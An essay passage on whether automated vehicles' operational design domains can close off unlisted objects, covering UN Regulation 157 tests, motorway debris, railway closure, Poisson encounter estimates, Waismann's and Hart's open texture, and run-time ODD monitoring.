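The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties to it. The current series of amendments took effect in January 2023 and raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. Smaller changes have followed, including one listed by GlobalAutoRegs on how the car records an aborted lane change.

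The approval tests include pedestrians despite the ban on them, which suggests that the ban does not guarantee the car will never meet one. The United Nations requires the car, when travelling at up to 60 km/h, to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. The approval authority has to place a stationary pedestrian dummy in the lane and, in another run, move one across it. It must also put a dummy in front of a leading car that swerves away, so that the dummy comes into view late. Tests of the forward detection range use dummies in the car's own lane and at the outer edge of each neighbouring lane.

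The same introductory sentence excludes cyclists, but the annex on track tests defines targets only for a pedestrian, a passenger car and a motorcycle with its rider. A developer who derived a list of object types from these tests would include pedestrians and omit cyclists, although both are banned. The difference reflects a decision about which violations of the ban to test, not a feature of the road.

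Above 60 km/h the requirement for pedestrians is weaker. When the system detects someone crossing, it must apply strategies that reduce the potential for a collision, but the text doesn't require it to avoid one. The ban on pedestrians presumably helps justify this. Few people would accept a car that might hit a visible pedestrian at 100 km/h in a town, but on a motorway pedestrians are rare enough that the remaining risk is easier to tolerate. Reduced exposure can support a weaker requirement, but it could not justify omitting tests with a pedestrian dummy.

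Some people are on the carriageway as a foreseeable result of ordinary motorway traffic. Drivers get out of cars that have broken down, and police and paramedics work on the road after a crash. The pedestrian tests may also be partly a precaution, since a pedestrian's death is so serious that regulators would test for it even if they expected no pedestrian ever to appear. The regulation contains no figures on how often people walk on motorways. Whether or not they belong to the ODD, the authority may also assess how a system reacts to two situations that the road type was supposed to rule out, emergency personnel directing traffic and a driver coming the wrong way.

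### Fallen loads and small branches

Laws and barriers at the edge of a motorway do not stop objects that arrive on vehicles. The United Nations defines an unplanned event as a situation "unknown in advance, but assumed as very likely in happening", in which the system must ask the driver to take over. Its examples include road construction, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. A system can therefore be expected to meet a fallen load during its life, and a Level 4 vehicle would have to deal with it without a driver's help.

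The type of load remains open, since a truck can carry almost anything. The tests leave it unspecified, using "a target representing a blocked lane" and another that lies partly within the lane. Both describe the object's position, not its type. A separate test concerns what the regulation calls a passable object, one that a car can drive over without unreasonable risk, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The system must not begin an emergency manoeuvre that demands braking harder than 5 m/s² for such an object, so it has to distinguish branches it may drive over from those it may not.

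Restricting a system to motorways can make some objects more frequent. Lorries carry much of their freight on motorways, and air pressure on a badly tied load rises with the square of the speed. A car on a motorway meets far fewer pushchairs and dogs than one in a town centre, but it may meet more pallets, tyre fragments and ladders. Whether the restriction reduces the number of unlisted objects depends on what the developer has listed. If the list covers the usual occupants of a street in detail but only vehicles for the motorway, the car may meet more unlisted objects per kilometre on the motorway.

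### Daylight and dry weather

Limits on time and weather affect which objects a vehicle meets mainly because people and animals have habits. Schoolchildren are on the streets in the morning and afternoon, commuters at rush hour, and drunk pedestrians mostly late in the evening. Restricting a vehicle to daylight makes some of these groups rarer but rules out hardly any type of object, since even a fox, usually active at night, can cross the road at noon.

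Daylight mainly affects how well the sensors work, so DGITM places brightness, fog, rain and snow under visibility. Suppose again that the system must have a 99.9 per cent chance of detecting every listed type within 80 metres. Restricting it to dry daylight may raise the measured rate for pedestrians from 99.5 to 99.95 per cent and so let it pass, but this does not shorten the list.

One of the Catapult's examples of a complex condition is a system that cannot operate at night on roads with pedestrians or cyclists, unless the speed limit is below 30 mph or there is street lighting. The system still meets pedestrians and cyclists everywhere by day, and on lit streets at night. The condition excludes only encounters with them on fast, unlit roads at night, which would be hard for the cameras.

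Weather is also harder to predict than darkness. Connected Places Catapult says an author can state a weather limit in terms of physical properties, such as raindrop sizes, or the effect on sensors, such as visibility distance. The physical properties relate more directly to the effect on the vehicle, but neither forecasts nor historical records contain them in enough detail. An operator checking in advance whether a forty-minute trip will stay within the limits therefore has to rely on a forecast that may not include the relevant quantity.

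A few objects depend on the weather, such as snowploughs, gritting lorries and slabs of ice sliding off truck roofs, which are all scarce in summer. A limit on wind speed has a more direct effect, because light objects such as empty bins and garden trampolines stay put in calm air. But the ODD limits only the weather at the time of driving, and debris can remain from the night before. Suppose a storm brings down branches at three in the morning and the wind drops by six. At seven, all the ODD's weather conditions hold, but the road is still covered with branches.

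### What a lower speed changes

A speed limit in an ODD can mean the legal limit on the road or a cap on the automated vehicle itself. DGITM sees little reason to use the legal limit as an attribute of the ODD. The system has to obey whichever is stricter, the law or its own design limit, so the legal limit does not determine whether it is inside its ODD. Even if the legal limit is used to predict how fast other people drive, the test scenarios should include extreme yet conceivable behaviour by people who break the law, since the vehicle can still meet a car doing 90 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit.

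A cap on the vehicle's own speed leaves the mattress where it is. The vehicle will reach it at any speed, so the number of stationary objects it meets per kilometre stays the same. What changes is the distance in which the vehicle can stop. Ignoring the time the system needs to react, that distance is

s(v) = v² / 2a,

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 5 m/s², a car doing 130 km/h needs 130 metres and a car doing 60 km/h needs 28 metres. The slower car can leave an object unrecognised for another hundred metres and still stop.

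For objects that arrive while the vehicle is on its way, speed also affects the count. Suppose that objects fall or step onto each kilometre of road at an average rate of λ per hour, whatever the traffic. The vehicle spends 1/v hours on each kilometre. The number of objects per kilometre driven that appear inside its stopping distance, too close to brake for, is then

n = λ × s(v) / v = λv / 2a,

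with all quantities in kilometres and hours. This number is proportional to speed. If one object lands on each kilometre every 100 hours, the faster car has one appear inside its stopping distance about every 100,000 km and the slower car about every 216,000 km.

The result reverses if one counts everything that appears within view, say in the 200 metres ahead. The slower car spends longer on each kilometre, so a new object appears in front of it every 30,000 km, compared with every 65,000 km for the faster car. A slow shuttle can therefore be safer than a fast car and still meet more unlisted objects per kilometre. Counting violations of strict closure would then wrongly rank the shuttle as less safe.

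### Fences, platform doors and private land

Physically closing a route is the most reliable way to keep objects off it, and railways have done this the longest. *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) adapts the international road standard to trains and distinguishes open from closed networks. A closed network has no intersections and carries only rail traffic. Underground lines are the standard example, and many harbour and industrial railways are also closed. The first line without any staff on board opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, and automated trains have mostly stayed on closed networks since.

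Running on rails removes many of the objects a vehicle could meet. In normal operation, trains share the track with no other kind of traffic, and signalling keeps two trains from occupying the same section. If strict closure held anywhere, one would expect it in a metro tunnel, where the list of objects would be just "trains of this line".

Engineers plan for obstacles and people on the track even where railways are separate from other traffic. IEC 62267, the international standard for automated urban railways on such networks, assigns either the staff or the system the task of preventing collisions with them. Operators of driverless lines commonly choose between two measures at the platform edge, where most people who could get onto the track are standing. Platform doors form a wall that opens only when a train has stopped behind it. Intrusion detection uses beams, radar or cameras to detect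 anything that enters the track area, and then stops the trains. It does not have to recognise the object, since anything that isn't a train is reason enough to stop.

Even with platform doors, objects can reach the track through the tunnel mouth, from the depot or during maintenance. A worker can forget a tool on the track, a trespasser can walk in from outside, and water or smoke can enter without a door. None of these is on the list of trains, so strict closure fails here too, though perhaps only once in several years of operation. The operator can accept that because the line's safety depends on stopping for any intrusion.

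The objects a train may meet on an open network are similar to those a vehicle may meet on a road. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon include people, animals and road vehicles among the moving objects, and note that animals can cross a main line at any point. Under accidents they add derailed vehicles, fallen trees, foreign objects hanging from the overhead line, and objects that should never be on the track, such as bicycles and e-scooters. Their taxonomy covers both kinds of network, so these entries are not evidence that e-scooters appear in metro tunnels. But the two specialists expect such objects somewhere on the railway, even though rules have restricted access to it for more than a century.

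A main-line train often cannot stop in time for an object its sensors detect, because its mass and the low friction between wheel and rail give it a braking distance that frequently exceeds the sensors' range. It also cannot swerve. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon write that the automated system can still sound a whistle or report the collision. Main-line safety therefore depends on keeping the track clear, and when an animal gets through, the train may hit it. A train weighing several hundred tonnes can withstand such a collision, though it can lead to repairs and cancelled services, but a taxi has to stop because its passengers and the people around it are more vulnerable.

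The track types in German tramway law, which Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon use to classify light railways, show that passengers lose access as a line is closed off from other traffic. A tram on tracks embedded in the carriageway can stop outside a shop, but it meets everything that uses the street. Other lines run within the road area but behind fixed obstacles such as kerbs or hedges. Cars rarely enter these, but people still cross on foot. Independent lines lie outside the road area and meet the fewest other people and vehicles, but passengers have to walk to the stations.

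Controlling access to a route limits what guided pods at airports and driverless trucks in open-cast mines can meet. A pod runs on its own track between a few stops. A mine truck runs on private land, where the operator decides who may enter, can ban pedestrians from the haul roads and can require every staffed vehicle to carry a transmitter. The operator then has a nearly complete list of the vehicles on site, because staff check each one at the gate. The truck can still meet rocks that have fallen from other trucks, roads washed out by heavy rain, and wild animals. It also serves only one route, from the pit to the crusher. Nobody has proposed controlling access to a city this strictly, because that would exclude the people the vehicles are meant to serve.

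### Five encounters instead of fifty

How much a limit achieves depends on the distance a fleet covers. Suppose, using invented rates, that a vehicle meets an unlisted object once every 2 million km in a city and once every 20 million km on motorways. Confining it to motorways would then make such encounters ten times rarer per kilometre.

Over 100 million km, one would expect 50 encounters in the city and 5 on the motorway. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none at all is

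P(none) = e^(−m),

where m is the expected number. For the motorway this gives e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent.

| Distance driven | City: expected number | City: chance of none | Motorway: expected number | Motorway: chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 km | 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 2 million km | 1 | 36.8% | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 20 million km | 10 | 0.005% | 1 | 36.8% |
| 100 million km | 50 | practically zero | 5 | 0.7% |

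The first row is one private car driven 20,000 km a year for ten years. Its owner will almost certainly never see an unlisted object on the motorway and may conclude that the list is complete. The last row is a fleet of 5,000 such cars over one year, on the same roads and with the same list. The manufacturer should expect about five encounters with unlisted objects. For a 99 per cent chance of none, the rate would have to be one per 10 billion km, about 500 times lower than the motorway rate assumed here.

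Real encounters are unlikely to be independent. Several cars from the same fleet may pass a ladder that has fallen on a busy motorway before someone removes it. If five cars meet each fallen object, an average of five encounters a year comes from an average of one object a year. The chance of a year with no encounters is then 37 per cent, rather than the 0.7 per cent it would be if encounters were independent. But the encounters come in groups of five, and if the cars run the same software, the other four are likely to repeat any mistake the first makes.

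Five encounters would not necessarily cause five crashes, because some unlisted objects will be harmless, such as paper bags, and a cautious system will stop for others without identifying them. Estimating the harm means multiplying the number of encounters by the chance that each leads to a crash. The ODD limits also affect that chance, through speed and visibility. If one encounter in ten led to a crash, the fleet would average five crashes a year in the city and one every two years on the motorway. A regulator might well accept the motorway figure and reject the city one, and that decision would rely on a crash rate.

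### New objects inside an old boundary

The example assumes that the rate of unlisted objects stays constant. But the objects inside a geofence change, some of them with the time of year. A team that surveys a district in June will not see discarded Christmas trees at the kerb or children in Halloween costumes. A year-long survey would record both but could still miss a street party held every five years.

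Other changes are permanent. A developer who listed everything on the streets of a European capital in 2015 would probably not have included rental e-scooters, which spread through many cities within a few years from 2018. They could arrive without any change to the map, the road types or the speed limits. The Catapult recommends treating a change to the road network as a departure from the ODD if the description does not allow it. The arrival of e-scooters does not change the road network, so it would not count as a departure under that rule.

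A complete list of object types can quickly become outdated. Suppose the motorway fleet starts with such a list, and then one new type of object appears. The fleet drives 100 million km a year and meets the new type once every 20 million km in the first year, with the frequency doubling each year. The expected numbers of encounters over five years are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, or 155 in total. On average, the first encounter comes after about ten weeks, and the developers can then start collecting images for an update. Until they have retrained and tested the system, every further encounter is with an object outside the list.

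A mine's safety manager can add a new model of grader to the list before it enters the site. In a city, people buy new kinds of vehicle from shops and online sellers and use them on the street, and the developers of an automated taxi learn about them when a camera records one.

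## Open texture and the terms of an ODD description

Two engineers can agree on every fact about a roadworks machine and still disagree over whether it is a lorry. If the list L includes lorries, they also disagree over whether the machine is on L. Philosophers attribute such disputes to open texture, which means that an unforeseen case can leave it undecided whether a term applies, however settled the term's use has been. The idea comes from a 1940s debate about what gives a sentence meaning, and legal philosophers later made it famous with the example of a rule about vehicles in a park.

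### Waismann's cat and his gold

Friedrich Waismann belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who held that a statement is meaningful only if observation can test it. He introduced open texture in "Verifiability" (1945), where he attacked the crude form of this view, in which the meaning of a sentence is the method of verifying it.

One of his examples is the statement "There is a cat next door". Suppose someone goes next door, sees the cat, strokes it and hears it purr, but the creature later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. One could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle what to call it. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, advise against reading this only as a puzzle about how much the observer can know.

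Gold is a harder case, because its spectrum seems to define it exactly. Waismann imagines a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it but emits a new kind of radiation. He grants that such things do not happen, but for him it is enough that they might. People define gold in contrast to other metals, which is all they currently need, and overlook the other directions in which they have not defined it.

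Shapiro and Roberts give a definition that can be written with a predicate P, such as "is a cat", and an object a. P is open-textured if

it is possible that, for some object a, neither P(a) nor not-P(a) is settled by the established use of P together with the facts about a.

The words "it is possible" mean that a term can be open-textured even if everything people have met so far falls clearly on one side or the other. Waismann claimed that most, but not all, empirical concepts are open-textured, and he contrasted them with mathematical concepts, which are closed. For example, no newly discovered number will leave people wondering whether it is even.

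Many philosophers now reject the gold example. Chemists define gold by its atomic number, and on the common view of such "natural kinds", research will eventually show whether a strange substance belongs to the kind. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they find open texture intuitively plausible for artefacts, such as cars, chairs and houses. Most of the objects in an ODD description are artefacts. Animals are the main exception, since a zoologist can say whether something is a deer. But how people classify things depends on their purposes. Shapiro and Roberts point out that tomatoes go with lettuce in a recipe and with oranges in biology. A driving system needs to group animals by weight and by how suddenly they move, which zoological classification does not do.

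### Short lists, vague words and open texture

If L contains cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles and pedestrians, and the vehicle meets a mattress, the mattress is clearly missing from L. The developers can fix this by adding it to the list.

A vague word has borderline cases along a scale. Waismann's examples are "heap" and "pink", and he thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts suggest, for instance, that people could agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Khastgir does the same for darkness in PAS 1883, using categories that a light meter can distinguish: night is less than 1 lux, daytime is more than 2,000 lux, and everything between them is low ambient lighting.

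More accurate rules cannot remove open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where doubt will arise. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child, so nobody had to decide which role made her the mother. Medicine then made it possible to divide these roles between two women, and established usage did not settle which of them was the mother. Speakers can respond by deciding the case, letting the word have two meanings, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". Any of these resolves the present case, but some open texture can remain.

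The term "pedestrian" also has unclear cases. A pedestrian usually moves at walking pace, has no protection in a crash and has the upright outline of a human body. Someone riding an electric unicycle at 30 km/h has the same outline and lack of protection but moves much faster. An engineer predicting movement would group the rider with cyclists, while one estimating injuries would group the rider with people on foot. Defining a pedestrian as someone moving at less than 15 km/h would settle the question, but it would also exclude a person sprinting for a bus.

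It was unclear whether L already covered the unicycle rider, though once the developers have added "unicycle rider", the list looks as if it had merely been too short. To tell an unclear term from a missing one, one can ask whether people who knew all the facts would have agreed, before the addition, that the object was not on the list. They would have agreed about the mattress but not about the rider, because some of them would already have counted the rider as a pedestrian.

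Vagueness and open texture can also occur in the same term. "Heavy traffic" is vague because nobody has said how many cars it requires. Setting a minimum number per kilometre would fix that, but it would not settle whether to count a convoy of forty small delivery robots, linked by radio and moving as a unit.

### A toy car in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but Hart asks whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concludes that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case and lack others.

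The aeroplane was not an idle example. Hart refers to a case in which someone had taken a stolen aeroplane across a state line in the United States, and the courts had to decide whether a law about stolen vehicles applied. (The Supreme Court held in 1931 that it did not.)

In the penumbra, according to Hart, the person applying the rule has to make a choice that deduction cannot make for them: "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars". The solver that Rafie and colleagues use to check ODD descriptions has the same limit. It can prove that a parking area with snow on it lies outside the ODD, but only after somebody has looked at what is on the ground and entered it as snow.

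Hart developed the point in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he called it the open texture of law. He argues that lawmakers know too little about future facts and that their aims are not fully determinate. If the world had only a finite number of features, and people knew these and every way they could combine, rules could provide for every case in advance. "Plainly this world is not our world", Hart writes. Shakeri's formal model defines the operational domain as the set of all combinations of chosen attributes, which gives it the same structure as Hart's imaginary world. The mathematics is sound, but it gives no reason to think that a real street has only the chosen attributes.

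Hart illustrates the indeterminacy of aims with an electric toy car. The people who made the park rule had decided that peace and quiet was worth excluding motor cars. They had not weighed it against children's pleasure in driving toy cars, because they had not thought of that case. When it arises, somebody has to decide how much quiet to give up, which also settles what "vehicle" means in this rule.

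Developers have unsettled aims too. A team that lists cyclists in its ODD has probably decided that the system must give them room when it overtakes, but may not have decided whether it should do the same for a riderless bicycle towed by a cargo robot. The bicycle moves like a cyclist but has no rider to protect.

### Fuller's objection

According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart's remarks about the clear cases were almost offhand, but they provoked a reply from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), he argues, against Hart, that a case is easy when people can see what the rule is for. A noisy car must stay out of the park whether the rule protects quiet or the safety of people strolling there, so nobody needs to ask which. But suppose that some patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect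 working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, but Fuller doubts that this settles whether the rule excludes it.

In another of Fuller's examples, a law forbids sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Although only the passenger was asleep, a judge who considered the law's purpose might fine the other man and let the passenger go.

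Taken literally, an ODD that excludes animals would end whenever a fly hit the windscreen, because insects are animals. No engineer would read it that way. The exclusion is presumably meant for animals large enough to damage the car or make it swerve, and anyone who knows this can tell that it covers deer but not flies, without a better definition of "animal".

Fuller is right that purpose settles many cases that the words alone leave open. But a term can serve several purposes, and the unicycle rider fits some of them but not others. A park keeper can also use knowledge of what parks are for when classifying an object, whereas a detector trained on labelled images has only the labels. And if purpose can override even the plain meaning of a word, as it does with the flies, a list of words is a weaker boundary than Hart's settled core suggests.

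### Did Hart and Waismann mean the same thing?

Hart cited Waismann's paper in an endnote, but scholars disagree about how much he took from it. The English phrase is a loose translation. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) reports that the philosopher William Kneale suggested "open texture" for Waismann's German "Porosität der Begriffe" (porosity of concepts). In *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton (2023) blames much of the later confusion on this translation. Without the words "of concepts", people could apply the phrase to law as well as language, and Thornton argues that Hart used it for a different phenomenon, closer to what lawyers usually mean by vagueness in the law.

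The examples support Thornton to some extent. Nobody has ever met Waismann's cat, whereas roller skates were already familiar when Hart wrote about them. A town council could have named them in the rule, so Hart's penumbra includes cases that a more careful author could have settled. But Hart also writes of cases that nature and human invention continually produce and that lawmakers could not have foreseen, which are much closer to Waismann's. It seems best to treat the two accounts as overlapping, with the toy car somewhere in the middle.

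Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, finds that Hart mixes two approaches to meaning: comparing a new case with a paradigm, such as the motor car, and checking it against criteria. The developers of a perception system use both. They train it on example images, which works like comparison with a paradigm, and they write criteria in the instructions for the people who label those images. A cargo bike with a roof and windscreen might resemble the small cars in the training set but meet the written criteria for a bicycle.

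Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, distinguishes the open texture of legal language from a supposed further openness in law itself, and argues that Hart was mistaken to think law must have this further openness. The argument about ODDs does not depend on that dispute. It relies only on the open texture of language, because an ODD description consists of words and numbers.

A more relevant criticism comes from Ben-Yami (2025), who objects in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* that Waismann does not adequately separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. If an automated vehicle's radar detects something low in fog that may be a bin bag or a fallen motorcyclist, the problem is one of knowledge, because a clearer view would show which it is. Even a perfect view would not settle how to classify the unicycle rider, since that depends on what the terms mean.

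### How an ODD inherits open texture

The case against treating an ODD as a closed boundary can be stated as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An ODD description bounds the objects a vehicle may meet by using general terms, such as "motorcycle" or "special vehicle".
2. People fixed the use of those terms on the cases they knew.
3. A new case can differ from the known ones in ways that leave it undecided whether a term applies.
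4. So the boundary of the ODD can be undecided for that case too.

Premise 1 holds for every public road, but a mine may be an exception for its vehicles. An operator who registers each vehicle at the gate can list them all by serial number. Whether truck 17 is on that list has a definite answer, even if people disagree about what kind of truck it is. The operator can't list the fallen rocks on the haul road this way, so the description still needs a general term for them.

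Premise 2 is a historical claim and is hard to dispute, since nobody can settle usage for cases they have never imagined. Premise 3, which is Waismann's claim, requires only that such a case be possible, and the unicycle rider is an actual one.

However, an undecided term leaves the ODD boundary undecided only if the possible classifications lead to different answers. Under the permissive default, the roadworks machine in the earlier motorway example is inside the ODD whatever its class. Under the restrictive default, it is inside only if it is a lorry, so the boundary is undecided for as long as the meaning of "lorry" is disputed.

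The restrictive default cannot resolve that dispute, because the engineers disagree about whether "lorry" names this machine.

The mattress shows that strict closure is false, because it is on the road and definitely not on L. Open texture does not show this. If it is undecided whether type(x) ∈ L, the object x is neither a clear counterexample nor a confirmation. The conditions C can also be undecided. If it is undecided whether the vehicle is on a motorway, it is also undecided whether strict closure covers an object it meets there.

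### Four terms from PAS 1883

The agent type attribute has to include vulnerable road users, whom Khastgir defines as easier to injure than people in cars and larger vehicles. The note to the definition lists people who "can" belong to the class, so the list is open. The unicycle rider belongs because the rider is more easily injured than a car passenger. A delivery robot crossing the road is harder to classify. It moves among pedestrians at their pace, but the definition presupposes that a road user has a body that can be injured, and the robot has neither such a body nor anyone inside it. One engineer may say that it is not a vulnerable road user because it cannot be hurt, and another that it should count as one because the vehicle has to give way to it as it would to a person.

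**Special vehicle.** PAS 1883 gives ambulances and police vehicles as examples but does not define the term. Much of the doubt about it therefore comes from the missing definition, not from open texture, and one sentence could remove it. For instance, PAS 1883 could define a special vehicle as one whose driver may legally pass a red light in an emergency. That would exclude a retired ambulance that a family uses as a camper van, although it might still look like an ambulance to a camera. It would not settle whether a police drone that lands in the road to block a lane is a special vehicle. The drone has no driver and is as doubtful a vehicle as Hart's aeroplane, but traffic has to obey it.

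The taxonomy classes road works and refuse collection as immovable scenery, although refuse lorries move, and so does a crew painting lane markings from a truck at 5 km/h. These activities are long familiar, so the difficulty is a poor fit between the categories rather than an unforeseen case, and a revision of the standard could fix it by allowing road works to move. Open texture appears with a machine that seals cracks while driving along the motorway at 80 km/h, with no cones, crew or closed lane. It is unclear whether this counts as road works or traffic, and nobody had to decide while repairs meant closing a lane.

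**Motorway** is the most nearly closed of the four terms, because a public authority decides which roads are motorways and a developer can copy its decisions into a map. Khastgir's note describes motorways as high-traffic roads where non-motorised vehicles and pedestrians are prohibited. This description usually matches the official status, but if the authority lifts the ban one Sunday for a charity ride of two thousand cyclists, the road no longer fits the description and is still a motorway on the map. The developers can choose to follow the official register, which gives a clear answer, but the automated vehicle will then be inside its ODD while sharing the road with the cyclists.

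A register works for roads because they stay in place and have an owner. No authority inspects each object and decides its type before it enters the road.

### Limits that come with a unit

One objection is that an ODD can use measured quantities, which leave little room for argument. A limit of 10 mm/h on rainfall is sharp once the author has stated how to measure it. Suppose it rains at 60 mm/h for one minute and then stops for nine. The rain exceeds the limit when averaged over the first minute, but not when averaged over all ten, which gives 6 mm/h. PAS 1883 requires the author to state the interval, so a description using either one gives a definite answer.

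This is a good reason to use numbers wherever possible, but types of object can't be defined this way, because no instrument measures whether something counts as a lorry. Even in the weather section, Khastgir could not always avoid human judgement. He classes snowfall by "human-inferred visibility" because meaningful snowfall rates are difficult to define, and asks that it be clear that only snow is affecting the visibility.

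Developers can measure some properties of objects, such as height, width and speed, and could require the system to detect anything in its lane taller than 15 centimetres. That limit is as precise as the limit on rain. But it applies equally to mattresses, dogs and delivery robots, so it replaces the list of object types rather than completing it.

### A class called "other"

Adding a class called "other" lets a description cover every object, but answering "No" to that class does not keep the vehicle away from the objects in it. The same method does work for lanes. PAS 1883 ends its list of lane types with "other special purpose lanes", and the sample checklist marks these "No". Developers can enforce that exclusion because they can mark every unusual lane on a map and route the vehicle around it.

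If the answer is "Yes", the system needs a response. The label "other" only rules out the named classes, so it isn't enough to determine what the car should do. The car should drive through a cloud of soap bubbles, brake for a rolling tyre and perhaps steer around a sheet of metal, and all of these are "other". Stopping for everything in the class would be dangerous, because a car that stops on a motorway for soap bubbles could be hit from behind by a lorry.

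A list of object types that includes "other" is exhaustive, but it may still not let the planner classify every object. An object is "other" if none of the named terms applies to it, so if it is undecided whether a unicycle rider is a pedestrian, it is equally undecided whether the rider is "other". Similarly, "pedestrian or not a pedestrian" covers everybody without determining which description applies to the rider.

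### Definitions and the people who apply them

The developers could instead stipulate a definition for each term and ignore ordinary usage. Hart considers this remedy in his 1958 paper, where a judge defines "vehicle" as something that normally travels on land, can carry a person, and can propel itself. This definition settles the park cases, forbidding the electric toy car and allowing bicycles, whatever the council would have wanted. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart writes that freezing a term's meaning in this way brings certainty but decides future cases "in the dark".

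That drawback may be acceptable in an ODD. A manufacturer can accept a silly classification of toy cars as long as everybody uses the same one, and a regulator would probably prefer a crude definition to a sophisticated argument about what a term means. But the words in a stipulated definition also need interpreting. For example, it is unclear whether a delivery robot "can carry a person" if a child climbs on top. Hart similarly argues that the rules lawyers use to interpret statutes reduce uncertainty but cannot eliminate it, because those rules contain general terms that need interpreting too.

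The definition must also be applied to the object on the road, usually by a program that labels whatever the vehicle's sensors detect. The program can label every object, including the gigantic cat, but this does not close the term. A perception requirement needs a standard for whether the label is correct, and the program's own output cannot be that standard. Developers normally get the standard from people who label the test images.

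Suppose a test set contains 960 people plainly on foot and 40 on electric unicycles. The system has to detect at least 99 per cent of pedestrians. It labels 955 of the people on foot and 20 of the unicycle riders as pedestrians.

| How the test team labels the unicycle riders | Pedestrians in the test | Detected | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As pedestrians | 1,000 | 975 | 97.5% | Fails |
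| As another type | 960 | 955 | 99.5% | Passes |

Under the second labelling, the 20 riders whom the system called pedestrians count as mislabelled, an error that a different requirement might cover. The system and the images are the same in both rows. A careful team will write its decision into the labelling instructions, but that decision is a choice about this case, and the team will have to choose again when the next invention appears.

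### How often undecided cases occur

A practical engineer may accept all of this and still argue that undecided cases are too rare to matter. Whether that is right depends on which kind of case is more common on the roads in question. Waismann's examples, such as the resurrected cat, are certainly too rare to plan for. But Hart's examples, such as roller skates and toy cars, and their modern equivalents turn up in parks every weekend, and a vehicle driving past the gates will meet some of them.

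That is a question about exposure, and developers would have to answer it with recorded driving. But if the program labels every unicycle rider as a pedestrian, the log will contain no undecided cases. To find them, the developers would have to ask several people to label the same objects independently and then look at where they disagree. They would also have to check the results, because some disagreements would come from blurred images or carelessness, and people following the same instructions might agree on an answer that ordinary usage leaves open.

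If the rate were tiny, a regulator could reasonably tolerate the remaining cases, as it does other small risks. If the rate were also lower inside the ODD than outside it, that would support a claim of reduced exposure. But L would still not be a closed list, because it would remain unsettled whether a requirement that holds for "every type on L" applied to the next undecided object, however many kilometres the fleet had driven without meeting one.

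## Detecting at run time that an object lies outside the ODD

A manufacturer that can't keep unlisted objects off the road could still try to build a vehicle that detects them and treats them like any other departure from the ODD. This requires ODD monitoring, a check that the vehicle repeats throughout the trip. Monitoring is fairly routine for a mapped boundary or a limit on rain, but much harder for a list of object types, because the perception system has no category for the unlisted object it would have to flag.

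### From a sensor reading to a stopped vehicle

In the 2020 edition of PAS 1883, Khastgir requires the ADS to "monitor itself and the ODD attributes" while it drives. The scope clause excludes requirements on how to do this, so a manufacturer has to choose the instruments, sampling rate and permitted error. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may do the monitoring instead.

The process has four steps:

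1. Sensors on the vehicle measure the surroundings, and outside services supply what the sensors cannot reach, such as a weather forecast or news of a closed tunnel.
2. Software turns these data into values for the attributes in the description, for example "motorway, daylight, rain 3 mm/h". Together, the values form the current operational domain (COD).
3. The monitor compares the COD with the ODD description.
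4. If a value lies outside the description, or soon will, the ADS responds.

Khastgir names three possible responses. The vehicle can change to a degraded mode and keep driving under tighter limits. A Level 3 system can ask the driver to take over. Otherwise, the ADS can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC). In one PAS 1883 example, which suggests what a degraded mode might look like, a system may travel at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain.

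Step 3 is the easiest to automate, for example with the solver that Rafie and colleagues use. Step 2 is harder because software has to produce the COD from camera images and radar echoes while the vehicle is driving. If the software leaves out the mattress in the middle lane, the COD describes an ordinary dry motorway, and step 3 finds nothing wrong.

### Position, rainfall and object type

A vehicle monitors a geofence by comparing its position with a map. The NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026), from an industry body for navigation maps, divides this work between a server and the vehicle. The server marks each road or lane as allowed or prohibited for a particular automated system. The system must not activate on a prohibited road, and the vehicle still runs its own sensor check before activating it on an allowed one. Permission can depend on the time of day. For example,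 a motorway system could be allowed only outside rush hour.

The server can use information that a single vehicle lacks, including reports from the rest of the fleet. If one car reported that a mattress was blocking a lane, the server could prohibit that lane for the cars behind, but the first car to reach the mattress would get no such help.

To detect that rainfall is outside the ODD, a vehicle needs a sensor and a threshold. Suppose the ODD allows 10 mm/h, averaged over the previous ten minutes, and a cloudburst of 60 mm/h begins on a dry day. The average passes the limit after 100 seconds, by which time a car at 100 km/h has travelled 2.8 kilometres in heavy rain. A shorter averaging period would trigger the alarm earlier, but also more often for brief showers. The developers can calculate both effects beforehand because they know which quantity they are measuring.

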